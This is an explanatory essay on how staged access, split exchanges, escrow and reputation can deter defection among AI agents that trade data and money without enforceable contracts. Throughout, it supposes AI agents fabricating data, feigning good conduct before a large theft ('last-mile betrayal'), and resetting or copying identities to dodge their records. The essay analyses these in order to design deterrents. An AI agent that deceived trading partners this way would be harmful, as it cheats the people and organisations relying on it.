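# Staged access and reputation as deterrents to defection among AI agents without enforceable contracts

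## The problem of trust between agents that no court binds

Staged access and reputation are two ways to make honesty worthwhile for parties who cannot hold each other to a contract. With staged access, one party hands over a resource or a permission in steps, each of which depends on the other's conduct in earlier steps. A reputation is a record of past conduct, tied to an identity, that others use to decide how to treat its holder. Both ideas are old, and Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that before the regulatory state existed, traders kept records of one another's behaviour and formed clubs that could shut people out.

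AI agents are a new kind of trader. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. It works for a controller, the person or organisation that runs and can replace it. Agents have begun to pay each other. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) describes an event in Abu Dhabi where agents bought coffee and then paid one another for services, with no human approving the purchases.

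The sums AI agents pay are still tiny. The best public record comes from x402, a protocol through which an agent pays for each request it sends to an online service. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million such payments over 280 days on Base, a blockchain, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 85% of the payments were fictitious or stayed within one cluster of linked accounts, so real trade between independent agents is much smaller than the count suggests. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 11.64 million payments over a later 30-day period, averaging about 5 cents.

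### A deal that nobody can enforce

Suppose a crop-insurance start-up in Nairobi runs an agent that holds photographs of fields. Another agent holds soil readings from the same region, and the only public information about its controller is a payment address. The two agents agree to swap data weekly, with each cleaning and checking a batch before opening it to the other. A batch would cost $100 on the open market. It is worth $80 to the agent that receives it and costs $70 to prepare properly, so a week of honest trade leaves each side $10 better off. But either agent could fabricate its batch at almost no cost, and the other would find out only when it used the data some days later. This would be defection, which means taking the benefit of a deal without doing one's own part.

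If the soil agent defects, the start-up loses $70 and has almost no recourse. Nobody can sue the agent or compel it to testify, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes. The controller would be a better defendant, but may be outside the court's jurisdiction, dead, hard to find, or without assets worth seizing (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, but Hadfield and Koh observe that agents have no comparable system of identity and registration. Even if the controller were nearby and easy to find, few people would go to court over $70, let alone 5 cents.

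Law could close part of this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person, whose name the registrar would hold. The registry would help the start-up only if the soil agent's controller had signed up. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) see no party with the standing to make everyone on the open internet sign up.

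The law still covers some dealings between agents. A bank whose agent buys computing time under a signed agreement with a cloud provider can rely on ordinary contract law. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations have agreed on shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. The problem of trust arises in the open environments, and in trades too small to litigate in any of the three.

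An enforceable contract is any agreement that a court, a platform or a program can make the parties keep. A program can do this well when it can check that the work was done. *The Agent Economy* gives an example in which one agent hires another to run a computation, and a program on a blockchain holds the payment until the worker submits a cryptographic proof of completion. No such proof exists for the honesty of a soil reading. A program can confirm little more than that a file arrived and has the right columns.

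Paying in advance protects the seller but exposes the buyer to non-delivery. Jin and colleagues found that software projects responded to payment failures by withholding the service until the payment had gone through. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post from a social network for AI agents that contains the buyer's question: what happens when Agent A pays and Agent B never delivers?

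### Why one exchange fails and many can work

Here is a single week of the swap. The first figure in each cell is the photo agent's gain, the second the soil agent's.

| | Soil agent is honest | Soil agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Photo agent is honest** | $10, $10 | −$70, $80 |
| **Photo agent defects** | $80, −$70 | $0, $0 |

If the soil agent is honest, the photo agent gets $80 by defecting and $10 by being honest. If the soil agent defects, the photo agent gets nothing by defecting and loses $70 by being honest. Defecting is better in both cases. The soil agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get nothing, although each could have had $10 if both had been honest.

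This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later explained the game to an audience of psychologists with the story that gave it its name, in which two prisoners can each get a lighter sentence by betraying the other.

A promise to cooperate changes none of the numbers in the table. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that assurances are "cheap talk" in deals where one side bears its costs early and the benefits come late, as when a customer pays a builder a year before the house is ready. They argue that this is especially true of assurances from AI agents, which a controller can start and terminate at will. Language models behave much as the table predicts.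 Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect when they play a game of this kind once.

Flood and Dresher, however, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in succession, and the pair often cooperated. When the same parties meet again, each can respond next week to what the other did this week. The harshest rule for responding, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to stay honest until the other side defects and then never deal with it again. Against this rule, a soil agent that defects collects $80 and nothing afterwards, while one that stays honest collects $10 a week for as long as the swap lasts. The agreement may then be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it without outside force because keeping it pays more than breaking it.

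Whether it does pay more depends on how heavily the later weeks count. Economists measure this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a gain one period later is worth now. At a discount factor of 0.9, $10 next week is worth $9 today, and $10 the week after is worth $8.10. The factor is below 1 partly because of ordinary impatience, since money in hand can earn interest, and partly because there may be no next week. For agents that trade weekly or hourly, interest hardly matters, and the discount comes nearly all from the chance that the controller will switch the agent off, change suppliers or run out of budget. A discount factor of 0.9 then amounts to roughly a one-in-ten chance, each period, that the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct.

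### The access example

The same reasoning applies to any resource that one party opens to another, whether data, computing time or the use of a model. The figures here are illustrative. A party receives access worth x per period. An honest user earns 0.1x per period. A defector takes 0.8x once, and the provider shuts it out for good. (The data swap is the case where x is $100.)

Write δ for the discount factor. The value of staying honest, V, is this period's earnings plus the discounted earnings of every later period:

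V = 0.1x + 0.1xδ + 0.1xδ² + …

Multiplying both sides by δ gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new line from the old one leaves V − δV = 0.1x, and therefore V = 0.1x / (1 − δ). This is the continuation value: what a party expects to earn from the rest of the relationship if it stays honest, here counting the current period. Honesty pays when the one-off prize is no larger:

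0.8x ≤ 0.1x / (1 − δ)

Defection yields 0.8x at once, the equivalent of eight periods of honest income. At a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side, which is the value of all future honest income, is 1.0x, or ten periods' worth, so the user stays honest. At 0.85 it is only 0.67x, or fewer than seven periods' worth, and the user does better to defect. The turning point is 0.875. This margin is uncomfortably thin because a provider cannot observe its partner's discount factor, which may be low because the controller has already decided to retire the agent within days.

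x appears on both sides and cancels. If the provider cuts the access from $100 to $1, the honest user's income falls from $10 to 10 cents and the gain from defecting falls from $80 to 80 cents, so a user who would cheat at $100 would also cheat at $1. A small stake is well worth having because it caps what the provider can lose, but it does not by itself deter anyone.

Changing the other numbers does change the incentive. The user at 0.85 defects, but would stay if honest use earned 0.15x per period, because the future would then be worth 1.0x. The user would also stay if the provider held the prize down to 0.6x, perhaps by limiting how much anyone can download at once.

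The condition also assumes that the provider catches every defection and never accuses an honest user. Suppose it wrongly shuts out an honest user 5% of the time. This risk lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855, so the value of future access falls to 0.69x. That is less than the 0.8x gained by defecting, so the user who was honest now defects. Missed defections also weaken deterrence, because a user who might not be caught can hope to collect 0.8x more than once.

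Even when the condition holds, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. If each agent in the data swap expects the other to cheat every week, its best reply is to cheat every week too, so that pattern is also stable. Tewolde similarly points out that proving a cooperative outcome can hold does not establish whether a language model will recognise it or carry it out.

### When the size and order of the stakes matter

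The stake cancels out because all periods in the example are alike and none is known to be the last. Real dealings often don't meet both conditions.

Cooperation breaks down most obviously when both agents know when the exchange will end. Suppose the swap stops after week 20. In week 20 there is no future business to lose, so both agents defect, because defecting yields $80 and cooperating yields only $10. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in week 19, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. How much a party can take at each point, compared with what is still to come, therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on how the parties split the exchange.

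The amount of access also matters when a provider doesn't know a user's intentions. Some users have a discount factor of 0.9, some have one of 0.85, and some plan to take whatever they can and leave. A provider can learn something about which kind of user it has met by giving a stranger $1 of access, which risks a hundredth as much as giving $100. But a patient cheat can behave perfectly at $1 and wait. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest.

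The prospect of growing access can keep a user honest who would cheat if access stayed level. Suppose access rises by 5% each period and the honest user's earnings rise with it. The value of staying honest is then 0.1x / (1 − 1.05δ). At a discount factor of 0.85, that is 0.93x, which is more than the 0.8x gained by cheating. Once access levels off, however, staying honest is again worth only 0.67x against 0.8x for cheating, and because x has grown by then, the user can take more.

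Finally, permanent exclusion does little to deter defection if the provider cannot recognise the defector when it returns. Reid and colleagues write that an agent without a verifiable identity can defect and then present itself as a different agent at the next interaction. If newcomers get full access, such an agent can take 0.8x every period. If they start with a tenth of full access, its second theft brings in only 0.08x, so it loses something by abandoning its old identity.

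Three manoeuvres that are hard for people are easy with software agents. In an identity reset, a controller replaces a name that has a bad record with a new one that has none, while the agent and its memories may stay the same. In copying, the same agent runs in two or more places at once, and a partner may not know which copy it is dealing with or whether one copy's record is evidence about another. In a memory reset, the controller returns the agent to an earlier state, so it no longer remembers what has happened since, though its name and public record can stay in place.

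People disagree about how to solve this problem. Some would split each exchange into pieces so that neither side ever gains by walking away. Some would begin with small stakes and raise them as a partner proves itself. Others rely on reputation because they think a good record can become too valuable to throw away. Sceptics doubt that any of these methods will work for software that its controller can rename, copy and reset. They would rather limit what agents may do and build ways to hold them to their agreements.

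## Splitting an exchange so that leaving never pays

A party that hands over a little at a time can lose only a little if the other cheats. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second has a reason to keep the money, and fear of this may stop either from giving first. If they split the million into a long series of small contributions, each can test the other without ever risking more than one contribution.

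In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientists Sandholm and Lesser (1995) turned this idea into a method for software agents. Such agents may operate under different laws, which courts enforce unevenly, and they can vanish easily. So Sandholm and Lesser looked for a sequence of partial deliveries and payments in which, at every step, both sides gain more by finishing the deal than by disappearing with what they already hold. If such a sequence exists, each side only needs to work out that the other would lose by leaving, without knowing its name, trusting its character or being able to sue it.

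People rarely have the patience to split a small purchase into dozens of parts, but software can do it easily. Agents already buy in tiny amounts. In the 30 days of x402 payments that Jin and colleagues examined, 16,892 buyers made an average of 689 payments and spent less than $38 each. Some of that trade may be fictitious, as most of the trade in an earlier count by Ling and colleagues was, but the payment system still handled the volume.

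Suppose the soil agent now sells its readings for money instead of swapping them. The buyer wants 1,000 readings. Each is worth 10 cents to the buyer and costs the seller 6 cents to prepare, so the full set is worth $100 and costs $60. They agree on a price of $80, which leaves each side $20 better off. The seller prepares readings as it goes, so it saves the cost of any it doesn't deliver. Assume for now that the buyer can check a batch as soon as it arrives.

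If the buyer and seller trade everything at once, one of them has to move first. A buyer that has received all 1,000 readings gains $80 by leaving without paying, and a seller that has received the full price saves $60 by leaving without preparing any readings.

Now suppose the seller starts by delivering 200 readings. The buyer still owes $80, but the remaining 800 readings are worth $80 to it, so it gains nothing by leaving. The buyer pays $32, which leaves the seller $48 to collect. The remaining 800 readings will cost the seller $48 to prepare, so it gains nothing by leaving either. It delivers another 320, and the exchange continues in this way.

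To put this generally, write r for the share of the readings not yet delivered and u for the dollars not yet paid. The buyer gains nothing by leaving as long as u is no more than 100r, the value of what is still to come. The seller gains nothing as long as u is at least 60r, the cost of what it still has to prepare. Both hold when

60r ≤ u ≤ 100r

Sandholm and Lesser solved for the largest delivery and the largest payment that are safe at each point. Here the seller can deliver until u equals 100r, and the buyer can then pay until u equals 60r. The first delivery leaves 800 readings undelivered, and each further round of these largest safe steps leaves 60% of the previous remainder, so the number falls to 480, then 288, then about 173. The factor of 0.6 is the seller's cost divided by the buyer's value, so the exchange takes more rounds when the margin between them is thin. Getting below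 1% undelivered takes 10 deliveries in this example. It would take 91 if each reading cost 9.5 cents to prepare and sold for 9.75.

Splitting also protects both sides from a partner that tries to change the price halfway. After a full delivery, the buyer could offer $50 instead of $80, and a seller with nothing left to withhold would probably take it. The buyer doesn't have this leverage if the seller has delivered only 200 readings, because it would lose as much as it saved if it walked away.

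### Why the last step fails

After ten deliveries, 8 readings remain, and a few rounds later less than one remains. Nobody can deliver half a reading or pay a fraction of the smallest unit of money, so one transfer has to be the last.

In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang (2002) worked out which exchanges are still safe when software agents can vanish "by killing their own processes". In their model, an agent can hand something over or leave with what it holds, and an exchange is safe if continuing is at least as good as leaving at every point.

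When leaving is free and every item is worth something to the party that gives it up, no finite exchange is safe, because whoever makes the last transfer gives up something valuable and receives nothing afterwards. If the buyer moves last, r is zero while u is positive, which breaks the right-hand side of the condition. If the seller moves last, u is zero while r is positive, which breaks the left-hand side. The parties can get as close as they like to the point where r and u are both zero, but they can't reach it by taking turns.

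Even if the last payment is only a few cents, the shortfall undoes the whole deal, just as a known final week undoes the data swap. The seller can foresee that the buyer will keep those few cents, so it won't prepare the last batch. The same reasoning then rules out each earlier exchange, back to the first delivery. Schelling's Red Cross example has the same gap, though he does not discuss the last contribution. Exchanging simultaneously doesn't help either, because each side would still do better by sending an empty file.

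### Items that are worth nothing to the giver

The impossibility depends on the last item being worth something to the party that gives it up. Sandholm and Wang therefore considered one-way items, which are worth something to the receiver but nothing to the giver. If the exchange can end with one of these, the last mover gains nothing by keeping it. Few goods are naturally one-way, but agents can create items that are.

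One way is coin ripping, which the cryptographer Markus Jakobsson devised in 1995. The buyer splits an electronic coin worth $80 into two halves, neither of which can be spent alone. It sends the seller one half, after which it can't spend the coin anywhere else. The seller delivers all 1,000 readings, because it will earn nothing without the other half. The buyer then sends that half, which is now worthless to it. The buyer risks losing $80 if the seller disappears with the first half, but the seller would gain nothing by doing so and would lose its $20 profit.

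Reputation locking does the same with a record of past deals. Before the exchange, the buyer lets the seller encrypt the record that the buyer shows to new partners. The seller delivers, the buyer pays to get its record back, and the seller sends the key. The key is the one-way item, useless to the seller and valuable to the buyer. This works only if the record is worth more than $80 to the buyer and the buyer has no unlocked copy that others would accept.

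In both schemes the last mover is indifferent. The buyer holding half a coin gains nothing by keeping it or sending it, so if sending it costs even a hundredth of a cent, the buyer does better to stop. The buyer could also demand $10 back before releasing the half, and the seller can't dismiss the threat because the buyer loses nothing by carrying it out. Theorists can assume that an indifferent party finishes the exchange. This is fairly reasonable for ordinary software, because an agent normally completes the routine its controller set up, and few controllers would bother to write a rule for withholding a worthless key. But the assumption is unreliable when the controller has thought of demanding the $10.

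### How a small exit cost completes the deal

An exit cost is whatever a party loses by leaving before a deal is complete, such as its reputation or later business. Sandholm and Wang call this a defection cost. Once it exists, the exact condition for a safe exchange is that at every step the gain from leaving is no larger than the exit cost of the party that could leave. In the soil example, give each side an exit cost of $5. The condition becomes

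60r − 5 ≤ u ≤ 100r + 5

When r reaches zero the buyer can still owe up to $5 and will pay it. When u reaches zero the seller can still have up to $5 of work left and will do it. So there is now room for a last step, and four rounds are enough:

| Readings delivered so far | Buyer's gain from leaving now | Total paid after the next payment | Seller's gain from leaving then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (25%) | $80 − $75 = $5 | $40 | $45 − $40 = $5 |
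| 650 (65%) | $40 − $35 = $5 | $64 | $21 − $16 = $5 |
| 890 (89%) | $16 − $11 = $5 | $78.40 | $6.60 − $1.60 = $5 |
| 1,000 (100%) | $1.60 − $0 = $1.60 | $80 | $0 |

After the first delivery, the buyer owes $80 and has yet to receive readings worth $75. Leaving would save it $5 but incur $5 in exit costs, so it would gain nothing. After the buyer pays $40, the seller has $45 of work left to do for $40 more in income, and leaving would again save $5 and lose $5. At the end, the buyer owes $1.60 for readings it already has, and it pays because leaving would cost more than that.

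The ties in the first three rounds are easy to remove. If the seller has delivered a total of 240, 620, 850 and 1,000 readings by the end of each successive round, and the buyer has paid a total of $38, $61, $75.50 and $80, neither ever gains more than $4.50 by leaving. Both then strictly prefer to finish, and the exchange still takes four rounds.

With no exit cost, each round leaves 60% of the undelivered part, so the deal never finishes. With $5 on each side, each round leaves 60% minus another 100 readings, and that fixed subtraction eventually brings the undelivered part to zero. Any smaller exit cost above zero also works but takes longer. The deal needs seven deliveries at $1 on each side and eleven at 10 cents.

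Even a small chance of future business can provide an exit cost of $5. Each deal earns each side $20, so if δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, all future deals together are worth 20δ / (1 − δ), which equals $5 when δ is 0.2. Ignoring interest, a one-in-five chance of trading again after each deal is enough to keep both sides honest. Without splitting, future deals would have to be worth at least the $80 that a buyer saves by not paying, which requires a δ of 0.8, or the $60 that a prepaid seller saves by not delivering, which requires 0.75. The best argument for splitting is that it makes honesty pay between parties who will probably never trade again.

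It is also enough for one side to have something to lose, as long as that side makes the last move. Suppose the buyer is anonymous and has no exit cost, while the seller is an established data firm with an exit cost of $10. The seller can deliver in four stages, bringing the total to 200, 620, 872 and then 1,000 readings. The buyer pays between stages, bringing its total to $42, $67.20 and then $80. The buyer finishes paying while 128 readings are outstanding, and the seller then delivers them because withholding them would save it $7.68 of work but lose it $10 of reputation.

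The method fails if the estimate of the exit cost is wrong. If the buyer's true exit cost is $1, its best choice is to leave right after the first 250 readings, which makes it $4 better off than staying and loses the seller the $15 it spent. That loss is limited, since delivering everything to the same buyer would have cost the seller $60. A buyer that pays the first $40 and never hears from the seller again also loses $15, because the readings it has are worth $25. From the second delivery on, both sides are ahead wherever the deal stops.

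### Instalments with no known end

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, found a way around the last step without an exit cost. The hold-up problem arises when one party spends money on something that benefits another, who can then refuse to pay for it. A data agent faces it when it spends computing time converting records into a format that only one customer uses. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the buyer can enjoy the whole benefit of the seller's investment without paying, and no court can verify what the investment was worth. If the buyer pays only at the end, the seller invests nothing.

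They then let the seller invest in instalments. The buyer sees each one and reimburses it, and if the buyer ever fails to do so, the seller stops investing. After each instalment there is also a fixed chance that the relationship breaks down for outside reasons. The instalments will therefore almost certainly end, but neither party ever knows that the current one is the last. The buyer always has some further investment to lose, and the argument that unravelled the soil deal has no known last instalment to start from.

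The instalments have to shrink. As the total approaches its upper limit, less investment remains to be lost, so the buyer will repay only smaller and smaller amounts. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer. The best possible total is 1, which costs 1 and yields 2, for a net gain of 1. The chance of breakdown after each instalment is 10%. If kₜ is the total after instalment t, the most the seller can safely invest follows from

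2√kₜ = 0.9 + kₜ₋₁ / 0.9

The first instalment brings the total from zero to about 0.20. A buyer that took it and refused to pay would get a benefit of 0.9, exactly what it can expect from staying, so it is just willing to pay. The next totals are about 0.32, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.49, so the instalments fall from 0.20 to 0.04 by the fifth.

Because the large instalments come first, an early breakdown does little harm. The parties get 70% of the best possible gain even if the relationship ends after a single instalment, and they get 90% on average. As the chance of breakdown falls towards zero, the average approaches 100%.

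Public bodies in the United States buy construction in a similar way. Under indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contracts, they order work in stages and, usually after a guaranteed minimum, can stop ordering if they find the contractor's quality too low. Pitchford and Snyder give passenger rail in Atlanta and housing renovation in Baltimore as examples. They also contrast their result with D. V. Neher's model of venture capital, in which the instalments eventually grow. The investor's position in that model strengthens as the project advances, because it builds up collateral. The seller in Pitchford and Snyder's model has no collateral and loses leverage over the buyer as the work nears completion. An agent that sells data is usually in the same position as that seller, since it can't repossess what the buyer has already read.

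The scheme's 90% depends on what Pitchford and Snyder call a crucial assumption, that the buyer can inspect and repay each instalment at no cost. If each step has a fixed cost, however small, the shrinking instalments will eventually be worth less than that cost. The parties can then calculate where they will stop, and the deal unravels backward from that point. People don't always behave this way. A builder may hammer in the last nail for free, and Pitchford and Snyder cite experiments in which players kept cooperating for a number of rounds in games that should, in theory, have ended at once. But a seller would be unwise to count on such goodwill from an anonymous agent.

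### What a trusted third party adds

A trusted third party removes the last step. In the soil example, the buyer deposits $80 and the seller deposits 1,000 readings, and the third party passes both on once both have arrived. Neither side needs an exit cost, and depositing is safe because a party that deposits alone gets its deposit back. *A402* (2026) describes a similar system for agents, limited to services that a machine can verify, in which a payment becomes final only when the provider has delivered a valid result.

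The drawback is that somebody has to run the service for every exchange, including the great majority in which nobody would have cheated. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, and describes the usual remedy, an "optimistic" protocol. The two parties trade directly, and either one alerts the third party only if it has sent its share and received nothing. Because each knows the other can do this, the third party rarely has to act.

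An optimistic protocol assumes that the third party has enough leverage to make a defector comply. An agent that has killed its own process can't comply, so the third party must either be able to replace the missing item or hold something of the defector's from the start. A deposit that the defector would forfeit is an exit cost that the parties have created in advance. With a $5 deposit from each side, the four-round schedule works between strangers. The third party never has to handle the $80 or the readings, but it must be able to tell which side left.

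Sandholm and Wang analysed exchanges where a third party handles everything, where it steps in only after a failure, and where there is no third party. The best method depends on what transfers, escrow and leaving would cost each agent, which the other agents don't know. Sandholm and Wang therefore also designed a negotiation protocol that gives agents a reason to reveal their costs truthfully while they choose a method.

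### Fees, delay and pieces that depend on one another

Each extra piece requires another payment. Card networks charge about 3% plus 30 cents per transaction, according to *Bajillion* (2026), a proposal for settling very small payments. Making four card payments instead of one would add 90 cents in fees to the soil deal, which is small next to the joint gain of $40.

The fees also increase the buyer's incentive to leave, because leaving saves it the fees on all its remaining payments. After the first 250 readings, the buyer has four payments left, so the flat charges alone raise its gain from leaving from $5 to $6.20. This exceeds its exit cost, so it leaves. The seller can prevent this by making the first three deliveries slightly smaller. But if the same deal were a hundredth of the size, with a price of 80 cents and an exit cost of 5 cents, changing the delivery sizes would not work with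 card payments, because one flat fee is six times the exit cost.

Fees are probably the most temporary obstacle. The x402 protocol already handles payments far too small to make by card, and *Bajillion* targets payments as small as a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Delay will be harder to remove. Jin and colleagues note that cards commonly take one to three business days to settle. Faster payment systems can shorten that wait, but not the time it takes to check the goods. If the buyer needs three days to tell real soil readings from fabricated ones, four rounds take about twelve days, and readings lose value as they age.

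Splitting protects the buyer only if it can check each piece before paying for it. If a buyer in a hurry paid first and checked later, the seller could fabricate the first 250 readings at almost no cost, collect $40 and lose $5 in exit costs, leaving it with $35. Honest completion would earn it $20.

A party can also hold back a step for strategic reasons, a case Sandholm and Lesser considered. It might hope that prices will move, or that its partner will grow impatient and offer better terms, and since it hasn't formally left, it may not pay its exit cost. A deadline after which silence counts as leaving would stop this, but it would also punish honest agents whose servers fail.

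The last difficulty is how large each piece of the goods can be. Just before a delivery, the unpaid balance must be at least the cost of everything the seller still has to prepare, minus $5. Just after it, the same balance can be at most $5 more than the value of the pieces still to come. Together, these limits mean that a piece can't cost the seller more than the joint gain on all later pieces plus $10, the sum of the two exit costs. Nothing comes after the final piece, so it can't cost more than $10.

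The order of delivery therefore matters. Suppose the readings are useless without a calibration file, and the file accounts for $50 of the seller's $60 cost. If the file comes last, the deal fails, because $50 is far more than $10. If it comes first, the deal works easily, because the buyer can do nothing with the file alone. All $100 of value is still to come, and the seller has only $10 of work left.

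A safe order is easy to find when the pieces are useful independently of one another. If each piece is worth at least as much to the buyer as it costs the seller, the seller should deliver the most expensive first and the cheapest last. Sandholm and Lesser's approach includes a fast algorithm for independent pieces in general. When the pieces depend on one another, the value of each can change with every combination that has already arrived, and 30 pieces have more than a billion combinations. In that case, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a safe order in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of pieces. If a good is useless until it is complete and can't be prepared in parts, such as a password, the seller has to hand it over in one step, and the exit costs have to cover all of it.

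## Starting with small stakes when the partner's intentions are unknown

Splitting an exchange works only if each side can estimate what the other would lose by leaving. With a stranger, that estimate is mostly guesswork, so people often start with a deal small enough that losing it would do little harm, and raise the stakes if it goes well. A company that finds a new supplier abroad may place a small trial order before a large one. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) cites a 2003 article in which the economists James Rauch and Joel Watson showed that starting small can make sense even when neither firm has anything to hide and both are unsure whether the partnership will work.

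A trial order costs money and delays the large one. It is worth placing when a failed large order would be expensive and another supplier would be hard to find. The buyer learns more from a trial that closely resembles the large order. A buyer of soil data, for example, might first ask for 20 readings from the same sensors that will produce the other 980. The trial will probably reveal faulty sensors, but it may not reveal a dishonest seller, because a seller that plans to fabricate the large batch can still take care over the small one.

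### The patient defector

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other's intentions. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. A "good" type benefits from lasting cooperation as long as its partner is good too. A "bad" type eventually betrays its partner because it values what it can take more than the relationship. In the data swap, either agent could be a bad type, and a bad agent that waits for a better moment to betray its partner risks being betrayed first.

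Hua and Watson's later version has uncertainty on only one side, so it is easier to follow and fits the access example. In that example, a user with a discount factor of 0.9 is a good type, while one with a discount factor of 0.85 is a bad type, because the future value of staying honest is only 0.67x, less than the 0.8x it could steal.

Whether a thief behaves well at $1 in order to steal at $100 depends on how fast the stakes rise. Stealing now yields 0.8x. If access grows at a rate g, waiting one period yields 0.1x of honest income and then the theft of a larger amount, which is worth 0.1x + 0.8δ(1 + g)x today. The two are equal when

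1 + g = 0.875 / δ

Below that growth rate the thief steals at once, and above it the thief waits. (The 0.875 is the discount factor that separates good types from bad ones in this example.) The provider can therefore bring thieves into the open early, but only by raising access slowly:

| Thief's discount factor | Growth per period above which it waits | Periods from $1 to $100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
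| 0.50 | 75% | 9 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 21 |
| 0.80 | 9.4% | 52 |
| 0.85 | 2.9% | 159 |
| 0.87 | 0.6% | 804 |

Impatient thieves reveal themselves quickly, but those who are almost patient enough to be honest take much longer to detect. A provider may reasonably accept a few of them instead of making every honest user wait 804 periods.

Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because a controller can leave an agent running at little cost, while a person who earns trust in order to betray it may give up years of their life. Suppose such a controller has a discount factor of 0.99. Stealing 0.8x won't tempt it, because its honest future is worth 10x. But some access exposes things worth far more than the access itself, such as a trade secret that the thief can resell. If the prize is 20x, the controller is a bad type again, and it will wait to steal if access grows by more than about 0.5%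 per period. At that pace, going from $1 to $100 takes 915 periods. It is more practical to keep the prize out of this kind of thief's reach than to wait for it to lose patience.

### Why pessimists can still trade

Watson shows that good types can cooperate in the long run no matter how unlikely each thinks it is that the other is good. The access example shows how this can happen when only the user's type is uncertain. Suppose the provider earns 10 cents per period on each dollar of access while the user is honest, and loses 80 cents on each dollar when the user steals. The provider believes that only one user in five has a discount factor of 0.9 and that the rest are thieves with a discount factor of 0.85.

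If the provider opens $100 of access immediately, it gains $100 from an honest user and loses $80 to a thief. It would lose an average of $44 per user, so it turns everyone away, including the honest ones.

Suppose access starts at $10 and grows by 5% per period until it reaches $100. Thieves wait while growth is above 2.9%, so they steal in the 48th period, when growth has almost stopped. But if the discount factor reflects the chance that a relationship ends for unrelated reasons, a thief with a discount factor of 0.85 has a 15% chance of disappearing each period, and only about one in 2,000 lasts that long. Until they steal or disappear, thieves behave like honest users. The provider earns about $9 from the average thief and $18 from the average honest user, or $11 per user overall.

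This result depends mostly on the thieves behaving well while they wait. If access grew by only 2%, they would each steal $8 in the first period, and the provider would lose about $4 per user on average. That is far less than $44, but it still isn't a viable business. Small deals therefore have to be profitable in themselves. If the early stages cost the provider as much to run as they bring in, the provider earns nothing from a waiting thief to offset the later theft.

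Honest users bear much of the cost of starting small, since the relationship is worth $18 to them instead of the $100 they would get with full access from the start. Starting at $50 would raise the provider's average gain to about $38, provided that it could stick to the plan, so a smaller start isn't always safer for the provider either.

### Sticking to the schedule

The provider might not be able to keep to an access schedule that starts at $50. On that schedule, the thieves steal in the 15th period. More thieves than honest users have dropped out by then, but only about 36% of the remaining users are honest. Opening access for that period loses the provider $15 per user on average, so it would do better to shut everyone out just beforehand. Thieves who foresee this will steal a period earlier, which gives the provider a reason to shut everyone out even earlier.

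Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) examines which schedules are best for the partners when they don't have to worry about renegotiating them partway through. The stakes generally start small and grow, and good and bad types separate quickly. The 1999 model adds the strong condition that the partners must never want to renegotiate the rest of the schedule, which makes separation slower.

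Hua and Watson show why a slow increase in access is hard to sustain. In one of their examples, about 38% of users are honest and access reaches its maximum in period 30. Every thief steals in the first period because the stakes rise too slowly afterward to be worth waiting for. But this means a user that behaves well in period 1 has proved its honesty, so the provider has no reason to make it wait another 28 periods and would rather skip ahead to full access. If thieves expect that, they will behave well for one period and then steal everything.

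The schedule that survives renegotiation lies between these extremes. A few thieves steal in each period, starting with those that have the most to gain. The stakes rise just fast enough to leave the next thief indifferent between stealing now and stealing one period later. The provider doesn't want to skip to higher stakes because it always has some doubt left, but the risk of theft is spread out enough that it doesn't want to delay raising them either. The stakes grow fastest at the beginning and more slowly later, when the remaining thieves are closer to being honest.

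When periods are short, Hua and Watson's equations give a simple rule for where to begin. If q is the share of good types, r the discount rate and c the cost of a theft to the provider, measured in periods of honest income, the starting level as a share of full access is

q^(1 + rc)

In their main example, r is 0.1 (equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.9) and a theft costs the provider one period's income. If a third of users are good, access starts at 30% of the maximum and reaches the maximum after about 83 periods. If a fifth are good, it starts at 17% and takes about 149 periods. If a theft cost eight periods' income, as in the access example, the starting levels would fall to about 14% and 6%.

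Venture capital seems to follow this pattern. The model predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before a public offering in industries that outsiders find hard to judge, and Hua and Watson cite two empirical studies whose findings fit. A provider that sells access to software agents could also write its schedule for raising access into a program that it can't easily override. It could then use a faster schedule, but would have to keep raising access even for a user it had come to suspect.

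### Growth as a reward for honesty

Rising stakes can both reveal a thief and give it a reason to stay honest. Growth in the stakes has the same effect as more patience. For the user with a discount factor of 0.85, growth of 5% per period raises the effective discount factor to 0.85 × 1.05 = 0.8925. This is above the turning point of 0.875, so the user has a reason to stay honest.

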